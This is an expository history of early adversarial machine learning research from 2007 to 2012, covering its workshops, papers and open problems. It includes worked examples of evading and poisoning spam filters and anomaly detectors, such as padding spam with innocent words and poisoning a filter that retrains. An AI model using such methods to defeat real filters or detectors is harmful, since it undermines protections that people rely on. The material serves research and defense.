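# The first workshops and seminars on machine learning in adversarial settings, 2007 to 2012, and the open problems they set

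## How learning systems came under attack, and the terms used for it

Secure learning was the 2000s name for the study of machine learning that keeps working when an adversary tries to defeat it. Most researchers now call the field adversarial machine learning. Its first regular meetings were a 2007 workshop at NIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences; the AISec workshop series, which began in 2008; and a 2012 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The journal *Machine Learning* also published a special issue on the subject in 2010. The people involved came from machine learning and computer security, and they listed problems that nobody could yet solve. To judge how many of those problems researchers have solved since, readers need to know what the systems of the time did and how an adversary could attack them.

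### Learning from examples

Most of the early examples were spam filters, which sort e-mail into junk and legitimate mail, and intrusion detection systems, which watch network traffic and raise an alarm when something looks like a break-in. Experts at first wrote the rules for intrusion detectors by hand. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) explain in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* that designers turned to learning because hand-written rules often miss new kinds of intrusion, while a program that has learned what normal traffic looks like can flag whatever departs from it.

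Such a program starts from a training set, which is a collection of past messages or network events, each with a label that gives its true class. From a family F of possible decision rules it picks the rule f with the smallest total error on that set:

f* = argmin over f in F of Σ loss(f(x), y)

Here x is an example, y is its label and the loss is a penalty for a wrong answer. Low error on old messages is useful only if new messages resemble them. This assumption, that future data follow the same distribution as the training data, is called stationarity.

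Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues observed in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) that essentially all data-mining algorithms treated the source of the data as independent of whoever was analysing it. Spammers deliberately break this assumption by changing their messages in response to what the filter blocks. Methods already existed for data that drift over time, as e-mail does when fashions change, but they make no allowance for drift that depends on the classifier itself.

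### A filter with five words

Naive Bayes, the most popular spam filter of the period, gave each word a weight equal to the logarithm of its frequency in spam divided by its frequency in legitimate mail. The filter added up the weights of the words in a message, added a constant for how common spam was overall, and blocked the message if the total exceeded a threshold.

A hypothetical spam filter is trained on 100 spam messages and 100 legitimate ones. It scores only the words present in a message, using base-2 logarithms, and blocks any message whose total score is above zero. The constant term in the score starts at zero because the training set has equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages.

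| Word | Spam messages containing it | Legitimate messages containing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 32 | 2 | +4 |
| offer | 40 | 10 | +2 |
| meeting | 5 | 40 | −3 |
| attached | 10 | 40 | −2 |
| minutes | 4 | 16 | −2 |

Suppose a spam filter adds up word scores, and it blocks a message containing "pills" and "offer" because the total is 6. If the spammer adds "meeting", "attached" and "minutes" to the end, the total falls to −1 and the filter lets the message through. This kind of attack is called evasion. The attacker changes an input so that the trained system misclassifies it, but does not interfere with training.

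Now suppose the filter retrains every week and counts whatever it delivered as legitimate mail. The spammer sends the padded message 40 times. "Pills" now occurs in 42 of the 140 messages labeled legitimate, and its weight drops from 4 to about 0.1. The weight of "offer" drops to about 0.2, and the constant falls to about −0.5 because mail labeled legitimate now outnumbers spam. The pitch without padding now scores about −0.2 and gets through. An attack that changes the training data so that the system learns the wrong thing is called poisoning.

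Poisoning can also make a filter useless to its owner. Suppose the attacker instead sends 100 junk messages full of "meeting", "attached" and "minutes", and users mark them as spam. After retraining, all three words have positive weights, and the constant has risen to 1. A colleague's note with the minutes of a meeting attached, which used to score −7, now scores about 3.6 and goes to the junk folder.

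### The vocabulary

Barreno and colleagues supplied the terms that the early meetings used. They called an attack causative if it influences the training data, as poisoning does, and exploratory if it does not. Evasion is a main kind of exploratory attack, but the older term "exploratory" also covers probing a filter only to learn how it decides.

Their scheme has two more axes. One separates integrity attacks, which get something bad past the system, as the 40 padded messages did, from availability attacks, which cause so many errors that people stop using the system, as the flood of fake meeting notes might. The other runs from targeted attacks, where the attacker cares about one particular message or exploit, to indiscriminate attacks, where any success will do. *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 survey by Biggio and Roli, keeps this scheme and adds privacy violations, in which the attacker extracts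 private information about the system, its users or its data. Barreno and colleagues also reserved the word "attack" for attacks on the learner and used "intrusion" for attacks on a computer, but many other writers did not make this distinction.

People also used "poisoning" loosely. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) covered both tampering with a filter's training and tests in which spammers only added words to single messages. Adding words in this way is evasion in the terms above.

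### The papers of 2004 to 2006

Theoretical work on attacks against learning systems appeared long before the spam papers. Barreno and colleagues describe a 1993 paper in which Kearns and Li proved that a learner that must keep its error rate below ε cannot, in general, tolerate an adversary who controls a fraction ε/(1+ε) or more of the training points. For a 10% error rate, that is about 9% of the data. Biggio and Roli nonetheless date the field to the work of Dalvi and colleagues in 2004.

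Dalvi and colleagues modeled spam filtering as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Adversary loses utility with every change it makes to a message and gains utility when spam gets through. It therefore looks for the set of changes that makes Classifier accept the message at the smallest loss, and makes them if the loss is less than the gain. To account for this, Classifier estimates the probability that an innocent-looking message is spam that Adversary has disguised.

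They tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. In the setting with the mildest penalty for blocking real mail, ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 of the spam messages when nobody had tampered with them. When Adversary could add up to 20 words per message, naive Bayes missed all 481. The adversary-aware version missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail.

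The assumptions explain much of this recovery. Each player knows the other's costs, the training data are clean (so the game covers evasion only), and Adversary doesn't know that Classifier has adjusted. When the game ran for many rounds with Adversary adding words, it never settled. Innocent words became less useful as Adversary overused them, so Adversary dropped them, which made them useful again, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels.

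Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that real attackers rarely have perfect knowledge of a filter. Their attacker knows which features the filter uses and can send test messages to see whether they are blocked. Starting with one blocked message and one delivered message, the attacker changes one into the other a feature at a time until the filter's decision changes. This gives the attacker two nearly identical messages on either side of the filter's boundary, from which to test other changes. For linear filters, which add up weights as naive Bayes does, Lowd and Meek proved that the number of test messages needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. With continuous features, the attacker can get as close as desired to the smallest alteration that gets a message through. With yes-or-no features, if all changes count equally, the attacker needs at most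 twice the minimum number of changes.

A companion paper put numbers on the threat. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One was naive Bayes. The other used maximum entropy, which also weights words but tunes the weights directly to separate the classes. They then counted how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through:

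| Attacker's access to the filter | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None; best word list from public texts | 112 words | 149 words |
| About 3,000 to 4,000 test messages | 59 words | 20 words |
| About 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 words | 9 words |

Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam. The effective lists contained words common in ordinary English texts and rare in spam.

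With no attack under way, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but it was much easier to beat for an attacker who could test messages against the filters. A buyer who compared the two only on unaltered mail would therefore have chosen the more vulnerable one. This is the argument for security evaluation, which measures how a system's performance falls as a simulated attack gets stronger.

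The only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective was frequent retraining. Before retraining, the attacks that used test messages cut the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and nearly 100%. Afterwards, both filters did about as well as they had with no attack. But the test used the same word lists that the filters had just trained on. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack against it, would find new words, and Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can do that. Retraining on recent mail also gives attackers a chance to poison the training data. Barreno and colleagues pointed out a year later that an attacker can shape how any continuously learning system changes, and that gradual shaping may be hard to notice.

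They also worked out what such shaping would cost in one simple case. Their detector draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its training data and treats everything inside as normal. It retrains on whatever it has accepted. An attacker who wants it to accept some point outside the sphere places data at the edge nearest that point, waits for the average to move, and repeats. If the detector starts with N honest data points, moving the centre by D radii takes at least

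N(e^D − 1)

attack points. With 1,000 honest points, that comes to about 1,700 attack points for one radius and about 19,000 for three.

This is an early example of a provable guarantee, a mathematical statement that no attack within stated limits can do more than a stated amount of harm. The exponential growth is encouraging, but 19,000 packets is not a lot on a busy network. The authors chose this detector because they could analyse it exactly, and did not claim it was state of the art. They described their proposed defences as speculative, including adding randomness to the decision boundary and penalising complicated rules. The paper ends with a list of open problems.

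### Learning for security, and the security of learning

Researchers had been meeting about machine learning and security for years by then, but mostly to discuss using learning for security, which means building a learner that guards something else, such as a network. Securing learning means protecting the learner itself. A better virus detector contributes to the first goal, but may do nothing for the second if its designers never tested it against someone trying to fool it. The early meetings covered both, so a paper presented at one of them was not necessarily about attacks on learning.

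The first workshops were about using learning for security. *Workshop on Data Mining for Security Applications* (Clifton, 2001) invited papers for a half-day event at the main security conference of the ACM, the American computing society. The ICDM (2003) workshop on data mining for computer security listed prevention, detection, response and attribution as tasks of interest. The call for the *CCS Workshop on Visualization and Data Mining for Computer Security* (ACM CCS, 2004) covered anomaly detection, worm propagation and visualising network traffic. Neither the 2003 nor the 2004 workshop listed attacks on the learner as a topic.

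The shift shows in a special topic of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* at the end of 2006. Chan and Lippmann (2006), in *Machine Learning for Computer Security*, introduced four papers on detecting or classifying spam, spam hidden in images, malicious programs and encrypted traffic. The paper on image spam used text-recognition software to read the words inside pictures. Commercial filters adopted the approach, and spammers responded by distorting the text so that people could read it but software could not. Chan and Lippmann ended by calling for classifiers that keep performing well while an adversary works to subvert them, and cited a 2006 paper by Newsome and colleagues on defeating a system that learned to recognise computer worms.

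The AIRWeb workshops on "adversarial information retrieval" dealt with search engine spam, which the *SIGIR Workshop Report* (2007) describes as techniques that push pages higher in the rankings than they belong. The series began in Japan in 2005, and just under 50 people came to the second meeting, according to AIRWeb's *Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web*. The word "adversarial" was in the title from the start, but most of the papers at AIRWeb (2007) concerned detecting spam or measuring trust, and the target of the attacks was a ranking, which need not involve a learner.

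These venues produce different kinds of document. A workshop is a short meeting attached to a larger conference. ICDM's *Call For Workshop Proposals* (2003) asked for "an informal setting for discussing innovative work in progress", with substantial time for discussion. Workshops therefore often take position papers, which are short, argue for a research direction and need not report new results. A special issue (or special topic) of a journal gathers longer, reviewed papers on one subject, and selection can be severe. Chan and Lippmann had 19 submissions for four places. For a Dagstuhl seminar, the centre invites a few dozen researchers to live and work together for several days, and the organisers publish a report of the discussions. There is no paying audience and no competition for paper slots.

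## The NIPS workshop, the AISec series and the Machine Learning special issue

Richard Lippmann and Pavel Laskov ran the NIPS workshop on 8 December 2007. Lippmann, of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, had recently co-edited the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* topic on computer security. Laskov worked at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute, and at the University of Tübingen. The workshop ran from nine to five at the Hilton in Whistler, Canada. The programme on the NIPS website lists a dozen other workshops that day, on subjects from music perception to driverless cars.

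*Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security*, the abstract for the NIPS workshop, lists two main purposes. First, the organisers wanted to compare security applications to see whether they shared problems, solutions and theory, and to find out whether machine learning "can indeed work well in adversarial environments". Second, they wanted security and machine-learning researchers to start talking to each other, and the NIPS audience to notice security. The abstract mentions adversaries who manipulate training data and others who vary their attacks to defeat new systems, so poisoning and evasion were both in scope from the start.

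Only two papers can be traced to the workshop with confidence. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor and Fingal, 2007) described how Google filtered e-mail and called it "a success story of real-world machine learning". It reported that the filter caught the overwhelming majority of spam and that users rarely felt the need to check the spam folder for misfiled mail. The users' behavior is weak evidence, because people who never open the folder never find the legitimate messages lost in it. The catch rate is easier to accept, but a filter can catch nearly all the spam in circulation and still be easy to beat for the few senders who study it, as Lowd and Meek's attacker did.

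The other paper is Ahmed, Feamster and Gray's *Learning To Predict Bad Behavior* (2008). Judging by its title, it was about using machine learning for security. Two papers are too few to show how much of the day was spent on attacks on the learner itself.

It is unclear whether NIPS held a second workshop on the subject by 2012. The nearest candidate is a workshop on robust statistical learning, held in Whistler on 10 December 2010. In its call for papers, *CFP*, Ravikumar (2010) listed adversarial machine learning as one of four research communities that worked on robust methods and rarely interacted. The others were classical robust statistics, robust optimisation, and the study of "dirty" models, which combine several structural assumptions to cope with untidy data. The mathematics overlaps somewhat, since a learner that is robust to every change within a given bound is also robust to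 the changes an attacker would choose within that bound. But the call does not mention spam, intrusions or an attacker with a goal, and its main example is data with very many dimensions, so it would be a stretch to call the workshop a sequel.

NIPS returned to the subject in 2017, ten years after Lippmann and Laskov's workshop, with a workshop on machine learning and computer security. The abstract, on the site of NeurIPS (the conference's present name), again gave the aims as bringing the two communities together and clarifying the foundations of secure machine learning.

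### AISec, 2008 to 2012

AISec, an ACM workshop, met every year. Most of its meetings in this period were held alongside CCS, the ACM's main security conference.

| Year | Date and place | Editors or chairs | Submitted | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 27 October, Alexandria, Virginia | Balfanz, Staddon | 20 | 9 |
| 2009 | 9 November, Chicago | Balfanz, Staddon | 24 | 10 |
| 2010 | 8 October, Chicago | Greenstadt | 15 | 10 |
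| 2011 | 21 October, Chicago | Chen, Cárdenas, Greenstadt, Rubinstein | 18 | 10 |
| 2012 | 19 October, Raleigh, North Carolina | Yu (general); Cárdenas, Nelson, Rubinstein (programme) | 24 | 10 |

Most of the submission figures come from ACM's *AISec '09* (2009), which gives the numbers for that year and acceptance rates for several others. It confirms that nine of 20 submissions were accepted in 2008. The contents list in *1st AISecCCS 2008* (2008), from the online computer science bibliography dblp, puts two of the nine under "Position papers", which leaves seven research papers. The 2011 figures come from Rubinstein's (2011) welcome message in *Proceedings of the 4th ACM Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence*, which also divides the ten accepted papers into seven research papers and three position papers. The sources give different names for 2012. The table follows the call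 for papers, while dblp's *5th AISec@CCS 2012* (2012) lists Yu, Venkatakrishnan and Kapadia as editors of the proceedings.

Over the five years AISec accepted 49 of 101 submissions, a much higher rate than that of the 2006 journal topic. The workshop was small, and submissions fell to 15 in 2010 before returning to 24 by 2012.

The stated mission changed a little between 2009 and 2012. In 2009 the organisers focused on using learning for security. They wanted the security and AI communities to collaborate more, which they thought was the best way to get the security and privacy benefits of the information by then available everywhere. In *Proceedings of the 5th Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec 2012)*, Cárdenas, Nelson and Rubinstein (2012) described a workshop on applying AI to security and privacy, and also on the implications of using such methods on adversarial problems.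 The call for papers (ACM, 2012) listed "Adversarial Learning" first among 18 topics of interest.

### What the papers were about

The titles of the accepted papers give a rough measure of how much attention attacks on learning received. The count below puts a paper under "learners under attack" if its title is about attacking or defending a learning system, or analysing the security of one. A paper goes under "privacy and usability" if its title, or failing that its session heading, concerns private information, people's identities, users' control of a system, or CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. The remaining papers, mostly on AI used for security, form the last group. The count excludes keynotes, invited papers and posters.

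| Year | Learners under attack | Privacy and usability | AI for security, and other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 2009 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 2010 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 2011 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 2012 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| All | 3 | 7 | 39 | 49 |

The three papers on learners under attack are the 2008 paper on open problems by Barreno and colleagues, a 2009 framework by Laskov and Kloft for measuring how secure a learner is, and a 2011 paper by Nelson, Biggio and Laskov on the risks of learning with an adversary present. All three were position papers; Laskov and Kloft's is grouped with them under the session headings in dblp's *2nd AISec@CCS 2009* (2009). So in five years AISec accepted no full research paper whose title was plainly about attacking or defending a learner.

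All three had Nelson or Laskov as an author. Laskov had also co-organised the NIPS workshop and was co-editing the special issue, and Nelson was a programme chair of AISec in 2012, by which time both men were at Tübingen. Rubinstein, another of the 2012 chairs, had co-written the 2008 paper with Nelson. The very small number of people involved helps explain why the field settled on a common vocabulary so quickly. It is also a reason for some caution about the field's lists of open problems, since a few research groups wrote most of them.

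Invited speakers did more for the subject than the accepted papers did. dblp's *3rd AISec 2010* (2010) lists no accepted paper plainly about attacks on learning, but J. D. Tygar of Berkeley, who co-wrote the 2008 paper, gave the keynote that year. Rubinstein explained that the talk led to an invited paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in the 2011 proceedings. Dawn Song, also of Berkeley, gave the 2011 keynote. Rubinstein introduced her as someone who used machine learning both to expose vulnerabilities in real systems and to build robust defences. One of the five posters listed in dblp's *4th AISec@CCS 2011* (2011) is on deployable adversarial classification models.

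Five of the titles could be classified either way. "Robust content-driven reputation" (2008) and "Robust detection of comment spam using entropy rate" (2012) both suggest resistance to manipulation. A 2009 paper on updating an anomaly detector when its environment changes concerns the retraining that poisoning exploits. "Tracking concept drift in malware families" (2012) is about malicious programs that change over time, perhaps in response to detectors. A 2010 paper covers authorship obfuscation, which means disguising one's writing style so that software cannot identify the writer. The rule puts it under privacy, but fooling a program that recognises authors is also evasion. Moving all five would raise the first column from three papers to eight, or about one in six.

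Titles are also a poor guide to what papers contain. A paper on malware detection would probably have the same title whether it included a careful test against an attacker who knows the detector or no attacker at all. "Mixed-initiative security agents" (2009) sounds like a paper on AI for security, but its abstract on the ACM page begins with how hard security decisions are for people and then describes user studies. The count also leaves out the 52 submissions that the committees rejected and what people discussed informally.

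Above all, the count misses work published elsewhere. In 2010, AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, published an analysis of poisoning by Kloft and Laskov and one of evasion by Nelson and colleagues. In 2009, Brückner and Scheffer presented their work on prediction games, in which a learner plays against whoever generates the data, at the main NIPS conference. Researchers with strong results could send them to better-known venues than a workshop, so the near-absence of such results at AISec does not mean that nobody was producing them.

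Still, the chairs put adversarial learning at the top of their list in the 2012 call and accepted no paper whose title plainly fitted it. Five years later, the workshop's summary, *10th International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec 2017)* (2017), credited researchers working where the two fields meet with creating a new branch called secure learning, and called AISec the primary venue for it. That may have been fair by 2017, but in its first five years AISec was mainly a place to present detectors, though a few people kept asking what would happen when somebody attacked those detectors.

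### From the call to the special issue

Laskov (2008) announced the special issue of *Machine Learning* in *CfP*, a message sent to a machine-learning mailing list on 23 January 2008, less than seven weeks after the NIPS workshop. He and Lippmann, the guest editors, described the workshop as an initial discussion of the key issues. Anyone could submit a full paper, but they particularly encouraged workshop participants to do so. They wrote that the behaviour of learning systems in adversarial environments was "currently not well understood". In their view, earlier work had found both attacks on particular applications and algorithms that were robust in particular scenarios, but the field lacked general theory and an understanding of what the applications had in common.

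Papers for the special issue were due on 31 March 2008 and final decisions on 22 August, but the issue did not come out until November 2010. The publisher's identifiers for two of the four papers contain the year 2009 and those for the other two 2010, so the papers probably got through review at different times. Because of the delay, work in the issue may be considerably older than its 2010 date suggests.

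All four papers built on earlier conference work, which the call allowed if it was significantly revised or extended. Yingbo Song and colleagues had presented theirs at CCS in 2007. Dekel and Shamir had presented a first version of theirs in 2008 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and Abernethy, Chapelle and Castillo had shown their method the same year at AIRWeb, the workshop on search engine spam. The fourth paper, by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, developed the taxonomy of attacks from their 2006 paper and illustrated it on a real spam filter. The issue therefore covered security, learning theory and web search, as the editors had asked.

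The closest thing to another special issue in these years is the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* topic that Chan and Lippmann edited. Chan (2007) announced its publication on 4 January 2007 in *JMLR Special Topic on Machine Learning for Computer Security*. All the papers in that collection were about detection or classification, but only one of the four in the 2010 issue was, the paper on web spam. Lippmann edited both collections, so the change of subject probably reflects a change in what he and his colleagues thought was worth collecting, as well as in what people were submitting.

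### Web spam

Abernethy, Chapelle and Castillo wanted to find websites that exist to manipulate search rankings. Most earlier detectors used either the content of a site or the pattern of links around it. Their method, WITCH, learns from both at once. It gives each site i a spam score f_i computed from the site's features, and chooses the weights w behind the scores so as to minimise a sum of three parts. In simplified form the sum is

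Σ loss(f_i, y_i) + λ‖w‖² + γ Σ max(0, f_j − f_i)²

The first part counts errors on sites that people have labelled. The second keeps the weights small, which helps the rule work on sites outside the training data. The third uses the web's structure by covering every link from a site i to a site j. The constants λ and γ set how much the second and third parts matter.

The third part penalizes links from sites with low spam scores to sites with high ones, but not links in the other direction, because honest sites seldom link to spam, while spam sites often link to honest ones, if only to look respectable. If a site with a score of 0.2 links to a site with a score of 0.9, the penalty is (0.9 − 0.2)², or 0.49. Training can reduce it by raising the first site's score or lowering the second's, depending on which fits the labels and the content better.

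The method reached state-of-the-art accuracy on a standard web spam benchmark and was efficient enough for large collections. But the benchmark was a stored set of pages, which could not change in response to the detector. Spammers control the links on their own sites, so they could avoid linking to anything that looks like spam, although they would lose some of the benefit of linking their sites together. They can also post links to spam in the comments on honest sites. The formula would then raise the honest sites' scores, which is an availability attack in Barreno and colleagues' terms.

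### Missing and corrupted features

Dekel, Shamir and Xiao studied one of the scenarios mentioned in the call, in which features present in training disappear when the system is in use. A sensor may fail, or a spammer may write "p1lls" so that the filter doesn't detect the word "pills". Globerson and Roweis had studied the problem in 2006. Dekel and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which an adversary chooses which features to delete or corrupt and can choose different ones for each example.

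With deletion only, and with every feature equally easy to delete, the learner's task looks like this:

minimise over w: Σ_i max over J with |J| ≤ k of loss(w · x_i without J, y_i)

J is the set of features that the adversary deletes, k is the largest number it may delete, and "x_i without J" is example i with those features set to zero. The learner minimises the error it would make on the examples after the most damaging deletion, whereas ordinary training minimises the error on the unaltered examples.

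With 100 features and k = 5, there are more than 75 million ways to delete exactly five features from each example. For a filter that adds up weights, though, the worst deletion is easy to find, because it removes the features that contribute most to the right answer. The five-word filter from earlier gives a spam message with "pills" (+4) and "minutes" (−2) a score of 2 and blocks it. If the spammer misspells "pills", the score falls to −2 and the message gets through. A filter trained for the worst case would rely less on any one word and spread its weights over several words that tend to appear together in spam.

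Dekel and colleagues gave two ways to train such a filter. One approximates the problem as a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The other modifies the perceptron, an old algorithm that processes examples one at a time and corrects its weights after a mistake. Both come with proven bounds on how often the trained classifier will go wrong on new examples while the adversary is at work. Experiments also supported the approach.

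The guarantees depend on two assumptions. The first is that new examples come from the same source as the training data before the adversary changes them. This is a weaker form of the stationarity assumption, since it applies only to the examples the adversary starts from. The second is that the adversary changes no more than a limit the designer sets in advance. This is awkward for spam, because a spammer who adds words corrupts features that were zero, and some of Lowd and Meek's attacks added more than 100 words to a message. A filter that had to withstand that many changes would probably have few reliable features left. The method seems better suited to cases where every change has a drawback for the attacker, or where the features are hard to alter.

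### Malicious code that rewrites itself

Song and colleagues studied the problem from the attacker's side. Shellcode is a small piece of malicious code that an attacker delivers through a flaw in a program. In polymorphic shellcode, software automatically rewrites the code so that every copy does the same thing but consists of different bytes. A detector that has memorised one copy will miss the next. The hope was that a learner could find what many copies had in common.

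Song and colleagues measured how much variety the code-rewriting tools of the time produced. They also studied blending attacks, which shape malicious traffic so that its statistics resemble those of normal traffic. Attackers were already using both techniques against real systems. Song and colleagues concluded that modelling the rewritten code with signatures (fixed patterns of bytes), or with certain kinds of statistical model, was probably intractable.

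The conclusion is probable rather than proven, because it rests on measurements of existing tools. It applies only to attempts to learn what malicious code looks like as a string of bytes. A detector might instead learn what normal traffic looks like, or watch what a program does when it runs. The blending attacks are a warning about learning normal traffic, but they don't rule it out.

Several members of the same group took up that alternative in *Online Training and Sanitization of AD Systems* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues), an extended abstract whose latest references are from 2007. They cited an early version of Song's paper among their evidence that signatures were becoming ineffective, and concluded that anomaly detectors, which learn normal traffic, had become necessary. They then had to deal with poisoning, because an anomaly detector usually trains on unlabelled traffic, which may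 already contain an attack.

To clean the training data, Cretu and colleagues cut it into small slices and trained a separate "micro-model" on each. The micro-models vote on every item, and items that enough of them classify as abnormal are removed before the final detector is trained. If an attack occurs in only a few slices, the micro-models trained on the other slices tend to classify it as abnormal. Detectors trained on the cleaned data caught about five times as many attack packets as the same detectors trained on the original data. To deal with false alarms, Cretu and colleagues added a "shadow sensor", a heavily monitored copy of the protected application that runs suspicious traffic and checks whether it does harm. The shadow sensor is slow, so it receives only traffic that has already raised an alert.

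The vote fails if an attack lasts long enough to appear in most of the slices, because most of the micro-models will then treat it as normal. To counter this, Cretu and colleagues proposed that several sites share their models, because they reasoned that an attacker would find it hard to imitate normal traffic at all of them at once. When the sites had faced the same attack and captured it in their models of abnormal traffic, sharing could raise the detection rate to as much as 100%. If an attack targeted only one site, the other sites would have no model of it to share.

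## Open problems listed between 2006 and 2011

Barreno and colleagues ended their 2006 paper with five areas for research: information, arms races, quantitative measurement, security proofs and the detection of adversaries. Most later lists rework these five areas.

### The five areas of 2006

Under "information" they asked how much a defender gains from secrecy, whether every exploratory attack becomes trivial once the attacker knows the whole system, and which attacks remain possible for someone who knows nothing about it. They followed the standard security assumption that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, and they noted that a system reveals some information each time it answers "Request denied". Answering their questions would require measuring how far an attack's success falls when the defender hides the training data, the features or the filter's responses. Lowd and Meek had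 already measured a little of this by counting how many fewer words a spammer had to add after sending test messages.

Two open questions were whether learners that keep retraining can avoid arms races, and whether game theory can provide a secure retraining strategy. Such a strategy would have to keep a spam filter's errors below some level in every round, however the spammers responded. The game that Dalvi and colleagues ran in 2004 did not meet this requirement, because the filter's performance never stabilized.

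Barreno and colleagues also wanted to measure the effects of attacks, so that designers could compare learning algorithms and estimate risk from the probability of an attack and the damage it would do. They noted that anyone can test an algorithm against one type of attack, but attackers will then turn to types the test left out. To solve the problem, a measure must also cover attacks that the testers didn't think of, and it is hard to see how experiments alone could provide that.

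The security proof Barreno and colleagues had in mind was a bound on the information a learner leaks, which would limit how accurately an attacker could reconstruct its current state. A crude bound is easy to derive. A filter that only blocks or delivers messages reveals at most one bit per test message, so an attacker needs at least 20 messages to identify one of a million equally likely filters. A minimum of 20 messages offers little protection, so a useful proof would have to show that some learner leaks far less. They pointed to work on digital watermarks, where researchers had calculated how much each probe reveals.

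The last area was when an attack's side effects, such as the drift that poisoning may cause or the odd patterns that probing may leave in the data, reveal the attacker. Barreno and colleagues suggested that after each round of training, the defender could test the learner on known intrusions and variants of them, and suspect poisoning if it misses too many. The defender could also watch for a sudden cluster of inputs near the decision boundary, which might mean that someone is probing it. They compared this to detecting port scans, in which an intruder tries a computer's network connections one by one, and admitted that port-scan detection had become an arms race. A detection rule would count as a solution if it had a known rate of false alarms and still caught attackers who knew the rule.

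The body of the paper includes a sixth problem that is not in the list. Randomizing the decision boundary makes a targeted attack harder but also causes more errors on legitimate data, and nobody knew how much randomness was best.

### The questions in the 2008 call

In their call for the special issue, Laskov and Lippmann approached the subject from the side of machine learning and asked how an adversary can influence the stages of learning. They named feature extraction, training and classification as targets. Feature extraction turns a raw message into the list of words or numbers that the learner takes as input, and a spammer who misspells "pills" is attacking this stage. Barreno and colleagues had explicitly left it out in 2006. A full answer would identify what an outsider can change at every stage of a system.

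Laskov and Lippmann also asked how much effort an adversary needs to achieve a given goal. This is a more precise version of the 2006 question about measurement, since the answer is a count of what the attacker must do, such as messages sent or data points planted. The 2006 bound for the sphere detector gives this number in one very simple case. The field had no way to get such numbers for the learners people used in practice.

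Two further questions sound alike but need different kinds of answer. One was about the possible trade-offs between accuracy and robustness, and the other was about how much performance and accuracy is lost by using specialised algorithms. The answer to the first, if it has one, is theoretical. It would give the lowest error on honest data that any learner could achieve while withstanding an attack of a given strength. The second can be answered by measurement. A designer trains the robust filter and the ordinary one on the same mail and compares their errors and running times. A measured loss does not prove that a trade-off is unavoidable, because a specialised algorithm may be slower or less accurate only because nobody has found a better one.

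In 2006 Barreno and colleagues described a similar tension but did not put it on their list. Building more into a learner in advance limits what an attacker can change by tampering with the data, but it also limits what the learner can take from honest data. Laskov and Lippmann posed this as a question to be answered. They also asked how well specialised techniques work in practice, which a proof alone cannot settle. They did not ask about information leaks or detecting adversaries, though their general invitation would have allowed papers on both.

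### Three directions at AISec 2008

The fullest statement of the agenda came that October at the first AISec, where Barreno, Bartlett and colleagues (2008) presented *Open problems in the security of learning*. They proposed three broad directions: bounds on adversarial influence, the value of adversarial capabilities, and technologies for secure learning. They wanted the paper to start a discussion. Marco Barreno had finished his doctoral thesis at Berkeley five months earlier, and its closing chapter discusses many of the same subjects.

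**Bounds on adversarial influence.** The aim here is to learn what an attacker can and cannot do to a learning system. A bound of this kind has two parts, a limit on the attacker and a limit on the harm:

if the attacker controls at most a fraction α of the training data, the error rises by at most B(α)

The limit could equally apply to the number of features changed or test messages sent. The field already had scattered examples, such as Kearns and Li's 1993 theorem. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, asked for a general framework to measure how much effort an attack requires and how effective a defence is. He thought Lowd and Meek's method of counting queries was a possible model, and named two bodies of theory that might help.

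One was robust statistics, which looks for estimates that a few bad data points cannot move far. If 99 genuine readings are all 10 and an attacker adds a reading of 1,000,000, the average jumps to about 10,010 but the median stays at 10. The other was prediction with expert advice, in which the learner follows a weighted vote of several predictors and reduces the weight of those that make mistakes. Its record provably stays close to that of the best predictor, even on data that an adversary has chosen. This guarantee is of little use if one attack fools all the predictors, because even the best of them then does badly.

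A proven bound is therefore useful only if its limit on the attacker matches what real attackers can do and its limit on harm is low enough for someone to rely on the system. The bound for the sphere detector errs on the safe side by assuming an extremely capable attacker, but it covers only that detector.

**The value of adversarial capabilities.** Barreno and colleagues wrote that an attack's success depends largely on what information and influence the attacker has. This problem includes the 2006 question about secrecy and also covers the attacker's influence.

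Barreno's thesis used cryptography to set a good standard for secrecy in machine learning. In a well-designed cipher, everything can be public except a short key, and an attacker without the key has no practical way to read the message. Barreno asked whether a learner has anything equivalent to the key. The candidates were the training data, the features and perhaps the family of rules from which the learner chooses. Hiding them would almost certainly hinder an attacker somewhat, but it was an open question whether it would make the attacker's task prohibitively difficult or only amount to "security through obscurity", the practice of relying on attackers not finding out how a system works.

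There is reason to doubt that any of a filter's secrets can work like a cryptographic key. A key is a random number, but a filter's training data look like ordinary e-mail, which anyone can collect. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that an attacker with any prior knowledge of the problem already knows something about the training set. An attacker can also observe the effects of a filter's secrets whenever it blocks or delivers a message. A proof that some secret works like a key, or that none can, would settle the question.

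Barreno also wanted to quantify information. He listed three starting points: his group's experiments, in which an attack on a spam filter worked better the more the attacker knew about the target message; the rate at which learners improve with more data; and the number of queries needed to reverse-engineer a classifier. These are measured in different units, and solving the problem would mean converting them to a common one, so that a defender could compare, say, the burden of hiding the features with that of limiting test messages.

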